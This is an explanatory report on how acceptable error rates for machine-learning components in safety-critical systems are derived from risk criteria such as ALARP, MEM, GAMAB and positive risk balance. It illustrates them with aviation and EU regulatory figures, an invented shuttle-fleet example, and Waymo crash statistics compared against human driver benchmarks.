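# Acceptable Error Rates for Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

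## What is an acceptable error rate, and why is machine learning a hard case?

An acceptable error rate for a machine-learning (ML) component is the largest share of its outputs that can be wrong while the system around it stays safe enough to use. An ML component is a part that engineers train on data instead of programming with rules, together with the processing steps just before and after it. Such components find pedestrians in camera images, read signs beside runways and mark suspicious regions in medical scans. All of them make mistakes, and more data and training usually make those mistakes rarer but don't eliminate them. Anyone who builds an ML component into a car or an aircraft therefore has to decide how many mistakes, and of which kinds, the vehicle can tolerate.

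### From a wrong output to harm

The vocabulary comes from general safety engineering. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so engineers can compare a very rare reactor meltdown with a fairly common car crash. Residual risk is the risk that remains after designers have applied all their protective measures, and it is never zero. A system is considered safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates, and each industry has its own rules for determining that level.

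A mistake by an ML component is several steps away from harm, and Burton (2022) describes the sequence in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Gaps in the training data or a badly chosen network design leave a weakness in the model. The weakness has no effect until an input exposes it, such as an image of a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van with the sun low behind. The model then gives a wrong output. Later processing, such as a plausibility check or a redundant calculation, may still catch the error. If nothing does, the component as a whole has failed, and the car may do something unsafe, such as hold its speed. The car is then in a hazard, a state that can lead to harm. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on where the pedestrian is walking and on who reacts in time.

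The error rate describes only one link of this chain, and the same error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, and the camera takes ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a given pedestrian for a whole second is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Now suppose the detector detects nine pedestrians out of ten in every frame but never detects the tenth, who is wearing a dark coat at night. Its error rate is still one in ten, but the chance of missing a randomly chosen pedestrian for a whole second is now also one in ten, a billion times higher than before.

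Distance also matters, because the car has time to recover from a miss at eighty metres but not at eight. The miss rate doesn't count false alarms, which can be dangerous too. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that an automatic emergency brake can cause severe harm when it acts wrongly. Burton therefore finds a requirement like "detect a pedestrian in the road" too vague. Engineers also have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the detector is allowed to miss them, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

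### Random faults and systematic faults

Before machine learning, safety engineers had a settled way of dividing this work. Hardware fails at random. Nobody can say when a particular contact will corrode or a particular joint will crack from fatigue, but records from many of them give a stable failure rate. Regulators can therefore set numerical limits, which aviation calls quantitative safety objectives. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a failure condition that would kill several people an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, compared with 10⁻³ for a minor one.

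Software does not wear out. Its faults are mistakes in the requirements, design or code that are present from the first day, and they make the program fail every time the same circumstances return. Engineers call such faults systematic. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, remark that a mechanical engineer who asks for a program's reliability will be unhappy with the answer, which is either 1 or 0. Under the FAA's definitions, likewise, errors may cause failures but "are not considered to be failures". Simple systems can be tested exhaustively, but complex ones have too many states to test, so the agency accepts development assurance instead, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous that work must be.

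A development assurance level specifies how much rigour an aircraft function's development needs. It does not include a failure rate, and DO-178C, the aviation software standard, warns against inferring one from it. However, EASA, the European aviation regulator, explained in a reply to industry comments that for development errors, a numerical objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process.

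The general industrial standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and sets a numerical failure limit for each level. A SIL 1 function that acts only when called on must fail on fewer than one demand in ten, and a SIL 4 function on fewer than one in 10,000. The standard also recommends statistical testing of software, as Daniels and Tudor note with some disapproval. So the older practice of excluding software from failure-rate calculations was never universal, and it is strongest in aviation.

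### Why a learned component fits neither side

A trained network that has stopped learning looks at first like ordinary software. Pai (2025) explains why in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The network is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output, and if it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. It does not wear out as hardware does. Adding a spare, the usual remedy for unreliable hardware, does not help, because a second copy of the network fails on the same image.

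Yet software can be checked rigorously only against a specification of what it should do. Certification regimes require that specification to be correct and complete before operation begins, as Rueß and Burton point out, but nobody has one for a learned component. People train networks to recognise cars, for example, largely because they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a car. The National Academies conclude that the data take the place of the specification. That specification always has gaps, because no team can collect every camera image in combination with every laser scan. Mathematical proof can settle some questions about ordinary programs, but for learned components it covers only narrow classes of disturbance and does not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely mainly on testing.

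An engineer who finds a fault in braking code can correct the line and check the correction against the requirement. But if a detector misses 2% of pedestrians at dusk in testing, the engineer knows that it will miss others in service and cannot list the images on which it will fail. The team can still follow strict procedures for gathering data and training the network, but everyone expects the resulting component to be wrong some of the time, and the team can state only how often.

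### What the error rate measures

It may seem odd to give a rate for something that contains no chance. The chance lies in the world, which supplies the inputs. Pai defines the probability that a model fails as a sum over all possible inputs x:

error rate = Σ w(x) · P(x)

w(x) is 1 if the output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The result is the long-run share of wrong outputs when inputs occur with these probabilities. Pai also proves that for a two-way classifier this equals the generalisation error, which machine-learning researchers already estimate from test data. The generalisation error here is the average loss on new inputs when each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each correct answer has a loss of 0.

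The factor P(x) does a great deal of work. Take a detector with fixed weaknesses and put it in two cities (the figures are invented):

| Conditions | Outputs that are wrong | Share of driving, city A | Share of driving, city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| Dry night | 10% | 9% | 50% |
| Snow at night | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| **Error rate** | | **2.3%** | **8.0%** |

The network's error rate has more than tripled, although the network itself is unchanged. A test set with equal numbers of images from the three conditions would give a rate of about 20%, which is wrong for both cities. An error rate therefore describes a component in a particular use, and it means very little if that use isn't stated. Estimating the distribution P(x) is a problem in its own right. Burton adds that for something as complex as automated driving, nobody can ever fully characterise P(x), so every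 measured rate only approximates the real one.

The definition of "wrong" also matters, because a box drawn a few centimetres off a pedestrian's outline is inaccurate but endangers no one. Burton therefore judges outputs against guarantees, which are conditions an output must meet whenever certain assumptions about the surroundings hold. For inputs that satisfy these assumptions, the probability of meeting the guarantees must reach a stated minimum.

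### Is the error rate a failure probability?

Pai argues that engineers can enter a network's error rate in a fault tree, the diagram that combines the failure probabilities of parts into the failure probability of a system, and treat the network much as they treat a relay. The fault tree can use this rate because wrong outputs have a long-run frequency, even though each one is fully determined. Pai expects regulators to demand both a numerical objective and an assurance level for ML components. Pai also applies the method to an aircraft braking aid and arrives at a limit of 0.1 on the probability of missing a sign in a single image.

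Recommended practice in aviation admits only hardware failures at the bottom of a fault tree, and Pai acknowledges that including a network's poor performance there departs from it. The derivation also treats successive images as independent trials, although successive video frames are correlated. Pai argues that this assumption serves only to set the requirement, and that testers must then check the component on real, correlated sequences. That is fair as long as they test the failure rate of the whole component. Checking only the limit per image is not enough, because the detector that never detects the dark coat also misses one frame in ten.

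Daniels and Tudor take the opposite view, though they write about software in general. They argue that statistical models of reliability usually assume each run of a program has the same chance of success, which is seldom true. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. If a program that mishandles 29 February had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then crashed the next day. They prefer to rely on rigorous development and mathematical proof, and they cite nearly thirty years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements.

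Two replies appeared in the same journal. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day case a textbook sampling mistake, since the test never covered the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, lists the requirements for a run to count as a trial: a known starting state, a definite success or failure at the end, and no influence from earlier runs. Clearing the memory before each run removes the counter problem. The result then holds only for the conditions in which the trials took place.

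The method has worked where those conditions hold. The main protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this limit. Demands on such a system may come a year apart, so one outcome plausibly does not affect the next. Littlewood and Strigini agree with their opponents that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in advance. They also reasonably observe that citing thirty years of good experience is itself a statistical argument, though a loosely stated one.

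The objections in this exchange do not apply equally to learned components. The counter objection mostly does not apply to a simple feed-forward network, the kind in Pai's example, because it keeps no memory from one input to the next. The leap-day objection becomes stronger, because the input comes from the outside world, which contains many more unsampled cases than a calendar does. Ladkin's conditions are a reason to count whole encounters with different pedestrians instead of frames, since encounters are much closer to being independent. Proof and review, the alternative that Daniels and Tudor prefer, are hardly available because both need requirements, and a learned detector starts without a complete set. Daniels and Tudor themselves call requirements the weak link, and give the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of software that correctly did what its requirements specified. Their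 argument shows how fragile an error rate can be, but it does not provide a substitute for one.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), of the railway company Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, regard most machine learning as statistical modelling. IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence from SIL 2 upwards, but they read this advice as applying to systems that correct faults or reconfigure themselves during operation. In their view, a network that does neither can have a SIL like any other equipment. Its errors must then count towards the permitted rate of random dangerous failures, which leaves a smaller allowance for hardware failures.

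Braband and Schäbe use the example of a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. At SIL 1, the function may fail on at most 0.1 of demands. They allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. Half of the algorithm's share, 0.025, covers the dangerous mistake of calling a "left" object "right". The other half covers the possibility that the averages and spreads learned from a limited sample are wrong. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the dividing line must then lie about two standard deviations from the average "left" object. At SIL 4, where the function may fail on at most 0.0001 of demands, the same division would put the line about four standard deviations away. A sample of ordinary size contains almost no data that far out to confirm that the bell curve still holds. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that a real application would have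 to justify assuming that curve.

Braband and Schäbe describe the software itself as behaving randomly, which is less precise for a fixed network than Pai's account, where the randomness is in the inputs. However, they are stricter than Pai about what the error rate must include, because they require each error to be weighted by its importance. They also want an assessor to examine the model as well as its results. They leave open which checkable assumptions would let anyone argue that a learned line dividing two classes of points on a plane is safe, when nothing is known about the process that produced the points. If even this problem has no answer, they conclude, at least some classes of algorithm should not be used in safety-related systems.

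## How much risk is treated as bearable, and who decides?

The error limit for a pedestrian detector has to be derived from a limit on the harm the whole vehicle may do. Somebody has to choose that harm limit, because no test of the detector can supply it. Engineers expect some risk to remain in a safe system, while in dictionaries and parts of the law "safe" means completely free from danger. A car could hardly drive at all without putting anyone in danger. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) warn that regulators who write rules with the absolute meaning in mind could leave developers in legal doubt or keep automated vehicles off the road.

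ISO 21448, a standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise even when no part has broken, lists four rules for justifying a limit on risk. Each rule needs a benchmark, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, and the choice of benchmark largely determines the limit.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks to a level that is "as low as is reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case on what this means dates from 1949 and concerned whether the National Coal Board should have secured the roof and sides of a roadway in a coal mine. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator,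 applies that test today. HSE tells its inspectors that a company can't justify leaving out a precaution by showing that the burden is somewhat larger than the benefit, or that it lacks the money. The greater the risk, the larger the disproportion has to be, but HSE has no formula for it.

The test needs boundaries, because some risks are too small to bother with and others are too large for any benefit to justify. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from 2001, expresses the boundaries as one person's risk of death in a year:

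| Yearly risk of death for one person | Status |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, usually with no further action |

The figure for workers comes from HSE's earlier document on nuclear power. HSE produced the first version of that document in 1988 on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. For members of the public, on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society", HSE made the limit ten times stricter. It defends one in a million by comparing it with the risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. People accept risks of one in a million or more when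 they use gas and electricity or travel by air.

The upper limits rarely decide a case, because even dangerous industries fall below them. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing (on land) died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Most disputes are therefore about risks in the middle band, and whether a further precaution is worth its cost. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. Inspectors usually check whether a company follows established good practice instead of comparing costs and benefits. There may be no established practice for a new kind of learned component, in which case HSE expects an explicit evaluation of the risk.

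Limits differ between countries. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists Dutch limits of one in a million a year for new facilities and one in 100,000 for existing ones, compared with one in 10,000 for large British plants. The Dutch authorities also prescribe the software for the calculation. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, they consider comparable results more important than absolute accuracy. This is reasonable, because an operator with optimistic assumptions can meet a strict limit more easily than a cautious operator can meet a loose one. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind its limits.

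### Minimum endogenous mortality

Everyone runs some risk of dying in a given year, and in rich countries that risk is lowest in late childhood. The rule of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) uses this lowest rate as its yardstick. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one death for every 5,000 people aged five to fifteen. Under the rule, a new technical system must not add significantly to that rate. Its proponents assume that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, and they allow each system a twentieth of the base rate:

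2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

This limit is one death a year for every 100,000 people exposed, ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public. It is deliberately based on the safest age group, because a risk that is small compared with a ten-year-old's other risks is even smaller compared with a seventy-year-old's.

Both inputs are debatable. Child mortality has kept falling in almost every country, and a base rate of one in 10,000 would halve the limit. The number 20 is a convention, and twenty systems that each just met the limit would together double a child's risk of dying, which is hard to call insignificant. The rule is still useful when a new system has no predecessor to compare it with, and it doesn't require an estimate of cost.

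### At least as good as the existing system

In French railway practice, the rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "overall at least as good") requires a new transport system to pose no more total risk than a comparable existing one. Because the rule applies to total risk, engineers may let one hazard grow if they reduce another by at least as much. The limit comes from accident records rather than a number fixed in the rule, and it tightens as each generation of equipment becomes the benchmark for the next.

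The level of risk treated as bearable also varies with the quality of a country's existing railway. The EU has calculated reference values for the risk to rail passengers, in deaths per passenger train-kilometre, with serious injuries included at a reduced weight. The value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ for the United Kingdom, then a member, 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ for Germany, 22.5 × 10⁻⁹ for France and 170 × 10⁻⁹ for Romania. The EU uses these values to monitor national safety performance, not to approve equipment. But if engineers took them as benchmarks for a new train, the Romanian limit would be about 60 times looser than the British one. The EU also has harmonised design targets for technical systems, and the European Union Agency for Railways' *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2017) covers their use.

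### Positive risk balance

A fourth rule, positive risk balance, requires a self-driving vehicle to have a lower risk of injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*). *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) reports that this rule now attracts the most attention for automated driving, and connects it with the recommendations an Ethics Commission made to the German government in June 2017.

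The rule resembles GAMAB, with the human driver as the existing system, except that the new system must be better than the driver rather than at least as good. The rule is easy to understand, and if the comparison is right, introducing the technology reduces the total harm on the road. But it is hard to choose which driver to compare against, since a tired eighteen-year-old and a careful professional differ greatly.

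### Aviation's scale

Industries differ in how far they accept numerical goals, as Berg (2008), in *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making*, observed. Civil aviation has a complete scale for large aeroplanes, with the FAA limits given earlier at its two ends:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
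| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

EASA's guidance explains where the last figure comes from. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. Because this figure applies to a single failure condition, it is not the permitted crash rate of an airliner.

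### The EU's figure for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It covers shuttles in a fixed area, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. The European Commission requires the vehicle to be free of "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must set an acceptance criterion that takes into account accident data where they exist, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

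The European Commission gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such systems to market. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and it appears only in a footnote. A manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. An amendment of March 2026, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change the footnote.

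Road statistics normally count deaths per kilometre, so the comparison requires a speed. At an average of 40 km/h:

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 40 km per hour = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per km

At 40 km/h, the footnote's hourly limit equals 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres, slightly below the British average. The actual figures in 2023 were about 3 in Great Britain, about 4 in Germany and nearly 8 in the United States. At 100 km/h the limit is only 1 death per billion kilometres, and at 20 km/h, a typical speed for a shuttle, it is 5, which is worse than the British and German averages. An hourly limit thus allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre, although collisions at low speed are easier to survive. National averages are only a rough guide, since they mix motorways with village streets and buses with motorcycles.

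### One shuttle fleet under every rule

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. A town runs 100 driverless shuttles, each for 4,000 hours a year at an average of 20 km/h, so together they cover 8 million kilometres in 400,000 hours. They carry five passengers on average, which gives two million passenger-hours a year, split equally among 10,000 regular riders at 200 hours each. The minibuses they replace caused 3 deaths per billion kilometres, counting people inside and outside the vehicle, and cars in the town cause 4.

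The calculation multiplies each per-person limit by the number of riders. MEM, for example, gives 10⁻⁵ × 10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year. It multiplies each per-hour or per-kilometre limit by the hours or kilometres the fleet drives.

| Rule | Deaths allowed per year | One death every |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 (riders only) | year |
| Positive risk balance, same journeys by car | under 0.11 | 9 years |
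| MEM | 0.1 (riders only) | 10 years |
| EU footnote | 0.04 | 25 years |
| Positive risk balance, same distance by car | under 0.032 | 31 years |
| GAMAB, against the minibuses | 0.024 | 42 years |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 0.01 (riders only) | 100 years |

The loosest and strictest figures for bearable risk differ by a factor of 100. Both come from HSE, and the principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies between them. The other figures still differ by more than a factor of four.

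Positive risk balance appears twice because the comparison depends on what the shuttles replace. Cars driving the same 8 million kilometres would cause 0.032 deaths a year. But cars carrying 1.5 people each would need to drive almost 27 million kilometres to transport all the passengers, which would cause about 0.11 deaths a year. A manufacturer can defend either calculation, but the second allows more than three times as many deaths.

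The EU footnote is also hard to reconcile with the EU's own definition of unreasonable risk. A fleet that only just met 10⁻⁷ per hour would cause more deaths than the minibuses did on the same streets. Its risk would be unreasonable under the regulation, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the footnote alone.

MEM and the HSE limits apply to individuals, so spreading the same riding time over more people can raise the total number of deaths allowed. Suppose 100,000 occasional visitors each ride for 20 hours a year, instead of the 10,000 regulars. The vehicles, streets and total riding time are the same, but MEM now allows one death a year instead of one every ten years. HSE reduces this problem by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed. If that person rides for 1,000 hours a year, the MEM allowance for the whole fleet falls to 0.02 deaths a year, however many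 visitors share this riding time.

ALARP can require an operator to keep reducing risk, which the table cannot show. Suppose the fleet would cause 0.1 deaths a year, and a second radar on every shuttle would halve this over a service life of ten years. The radars would prevent 0.5 deaths, worth £500,000 at HSE's 2001 figure. At £8,000 per shuttle they would cost £800,000, or 1.6 times the benefit. Few inspectors would call that grossly disproportionate, so the operator would have to fit them. At £30,000 per shuttle the ratio would be six, and the operator might have a case for refusing. Under GAMAB or a positive risk balance, by contrast, an operator who has beaten the benchmark can stop, even if the next improvement costs almost nothing.

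### Who bears the risk, and who gains?

A passenger gets a ride in exchange for the risk, while a pedestrian on the same street never agreed to the risk and may get nothing in return. A fall in total deaths can hide a shift in risk from passengers to people outside the vehicles. Suppose the minibuses caused 0.012 deaths a year among passengers and 0.012 among people outside, and the shuttles cause 0.004 and 0.018. Total deaths fall from 0.024 to 0.022, so the fleet satisfies GAMAB and also does better than the cars, but the risk to people outside the vehicles has risen by half.

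With a learned component, the extra risk may be even more concentrated. If the detector fails mainly on people in dark coats at night, as in the earlier example, the whole increase could fall on the few residents who walk home from a late shift. HSE met a similar problem with domestic gas. Gas killed an average of about 1 person in 1.5 million a year across the British population, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a much greater risk. HSE enforced the rules against those landlords despite the low average.

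In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that the residual risk from robots that keep learning after release is acceptable only if the possible harm has credible limits and the decision to tolerate the risk is publicly justified and open to revision. The justification depends partly on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain redress. They also distinguish acceptance from acceptability, since people may put up with a technology because they lack information or a realistic alternative, even if its risks are unfair.

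Defenders of numerical rules can answer part of this objection well, because an assessor can apply a limit to each group separately. HSE recommends constructing several hypothetical people to represent the different populations exposed. It also tells inspectors to subtract any risk that a precaution moves elsewhere from the precaution's benefit. If a fan blows fumes out of a workshop and into the street, the harm to passers-by reduces the benefit of the fan. The EU regulation forbids a driving system from ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants, though this provision covers behaviour in an emergency, not accident statistics.

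Those who care most about total risk object that a rule against ever making any group worse off would give every group a veto, and could keep a more dangerous system in service to avoid a small increase in risk for one group. HSE argues that criteria based only on individual rights lead assessors to assume unrealistic worst cases and spend disproportionately, while criteria that only balance costs and benefits set no limit on the risk to any one person. Its framework therefore limits individual risk and weighs costs below that limit. This seems the most defensible arrangement for learned components too, provided that someone has identified the groups they serve badly.

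### Injuries and large fleets

The EU's indicative figure counts only deaths, and a system can reduce deaths while hurting more people. For example, the shuttles might cause 0.02 deaths a year against the minibuses' 0.024, but brake hard for pedestrians who are not there and throw standing passengers to the floor. These false alarms might raise serious injuries from one a year to three. European railway statistics count a serious injury as a tenth of a death. On that scale the shuttles score 0.32 and the minibuses 0.124, which makes the shuttles more than twice as harmful.

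The weight of a tenth is a judgement, and other rules rest on different judgements. HSE assigns injuries a monetary value based on how society rates them against the risk of death. EN 50126 gives MEM separate limits of 10⁻⁴ serious injuries and 10⁻³ light injuries per person per year. Op den Camp and de Gelder's definition of a positive risk balance includes injuries. Counting only deaths has one practical advantage, because authorities record deaths far more completely than injuries. But the Commission evidently knew of the danger to standing passengers, because the same regulation generally limits acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in vehicles that carry them, with exceptions for emergencies.

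Fleet size raises a different objection. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, one shuttle running 4,000 hours a year would cause a death every 2,500 years on average, which hardly anyone would object to. A million such shuttles would cause 400 deaths a year. HSE acknowledges that a low average risk to each individual can add up to a total that society won't accept.

Supporters of the comparative rules reply that most of the 400 deaths would replace deaths caused by cars. A million shuttles would cover 80 billion kilometres a year, and cars driving that distance at the town's rate would cause 320 deaths. On this view, the shuttles should be counted as causing 80 extra deaths rather than 400, and a fleet that met a positive risk balance would save lives at any size. This argument holds only where the shuttles replace car journeys, and not for journeys that people make only because the shuttles exist or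 for streets that had no traffic before.

The vehicles in a large fleet also share weaknesses. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but a million shuttles with the same network would all fail on the same kind of image, and a faulty software update could reach all of them in one night. HSE holds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. For major industrial sites, it treats an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 years. That criterion goes back to the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns against applying it to very different hazards, and many separate collisions with a single cause differ from one accident at an industrial site.

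One approach is to make the limit depend on the number of vehicles. Junietz, Steininger and Winner compared accepted risks in other fields with those of road traffic, and concluded that the acceptable risk of automated vehicles varies with their share of traffic and with the group of people affected. In practice, the EU has limited the number of vehicles through its small-series scheme, which allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. At the indicative rate, 1,500 shuttles would cause at most 0.6 deaths a year. In March 2026 the Commission judged large-scale deployment technically possible and began to lift the cap, starting with valet parking.

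### Who decides?

In Britain the regulator proposes the limits, and the courts make the final decision on whether an employer has done enough. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, gives no explicit limit. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers instead grade each hazard by severity, exposure and how well people can control it, then apply the measures prescribed for that grade. This was enough for driver assistance, because a human could overrule the system and so served as the reference for accepted risk, but a driverless vehicle has no such reference. Salem and colleagues say society must negotiate which criterion to use, and they treat that choice as outside the engineers' task.

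In the EU, vehicle manufacturers and approval authorities now largely negotiate acceptable risk between themselves. The manufacturer chooses the criterion and gathers the evidence, and the authority decides whether the residual risk is acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. Van Lier and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act likewise requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but does not fully specify how. In June 2026, the UN body for vehicle rules adopted its own regulation on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

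This division of labour is practical because the manufacturer knows its system best and no single number suits both a valet-parking function and a motorway truck. However, the shuttle example showed that the choice between respectable rules can change the allowance more than fourfold, and the manufacturer profits from a larger allowance. The people most affected by the choice, such as pedestrians, have no say in it unless the authority represents them.

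In the abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Keiichi Ito argues that society has long tolerated the dangers of traffic for its own benefit while blaming accidents almost entirely on individual drivers, and that this becomes untenable once no driver's judgement is involved. Ito proposes shifting liability to the public authorities that approve and supervise autonomous vehicles, with manufacturers paying into a fund modelled on compensation for nuclear damage. An authority liable for deaths within the accepted risk limit would have a direct reason to examine how the manufacturer arrived at that limit. It might also become reluctant to approve any vehicles, even those that would kill fewer people than the drivers they replace.

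## Is it enough for a machine to do better than a human?

A positive risk balance compares a self-driving vehicle with a human driver. Manufacturers, researchers and lawmakers have chosen different drivers for the comparison, and the limit on the vehicle depends on which driver they choose.

### Which human driver?

The easiest benchmark is the average driver. An analyst divides the number of crashes in an area by all the miles people drove there, including the miles they drove drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses this benchmark for its public crash statistics. The comparison shows how the current number of crashes changes when the company's cars take over some of the driving.

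A machine does not drink or text, so one could reasonably expect it to match a driver who does neither. When Waymo studies how well its software avoids collisions, it compares the software with a model of a driver who is sober and looking at the danger. Waymo can't publish a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 and working documents of the UN body for vehicle rules refer to a "competent and careful" driver, as Andrew Miller notes in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026). This benchmark describes conduct and sets no crash rate. An assessor can fault the machine for a collision that a competent and careful driver would have avoided, however good the machine's average record is. But experts may disagree about what such a driver could have done in the half-second available.

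The last candidate is a human in a modern car with driver assistance. In a study of 25 million driverless miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of cars, and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The two percentages imply that the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the general population (0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8). For property damage, the difference was about 14%. Automatic emergency braking could account for much of the difference, since Waymo estimates that it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes.

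In the town from the shuttle example, cars cause 4 deaths per billion kilometres. Suppose that impaired or distracted drivers do a tenth of the driving and cause a third of the deaths. Everyone else then causes (4 × 2/3) ÷ 0.9, or about 3 deaths per billion kilometres. Suppose also that newer cars reduce deaths by a fifth, as they seem to reduce injury claims.

| Benchmark | Deaths per billion km |
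|---|---|
| Average driver | 4.0 |
| Average driver in a newer car | 3.2 |
| Sober, attentive driver | 3.0 |
| Sober, attentive driver in a newer car | 2.4 |
| Ten times safer than the average driver | 0.4 |

A machine that causes 3.5 deaths per billion kilometres beats only the first benchmark. The fairest comparison is with the driving that the machine replaces. A driverless taxi that takes a drunk person home may replace a driver far worse than average, while one that competes with a professional in a new car replaces a better driver than average. Waymo has found no public data on crashes and mileage that could be used to calculate a crash rate for taxi drivers.

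### What the deployed cars have done

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the car.

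Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and including only passenger vehicles. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars adds two crashed vehicles to the human statistics, but a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

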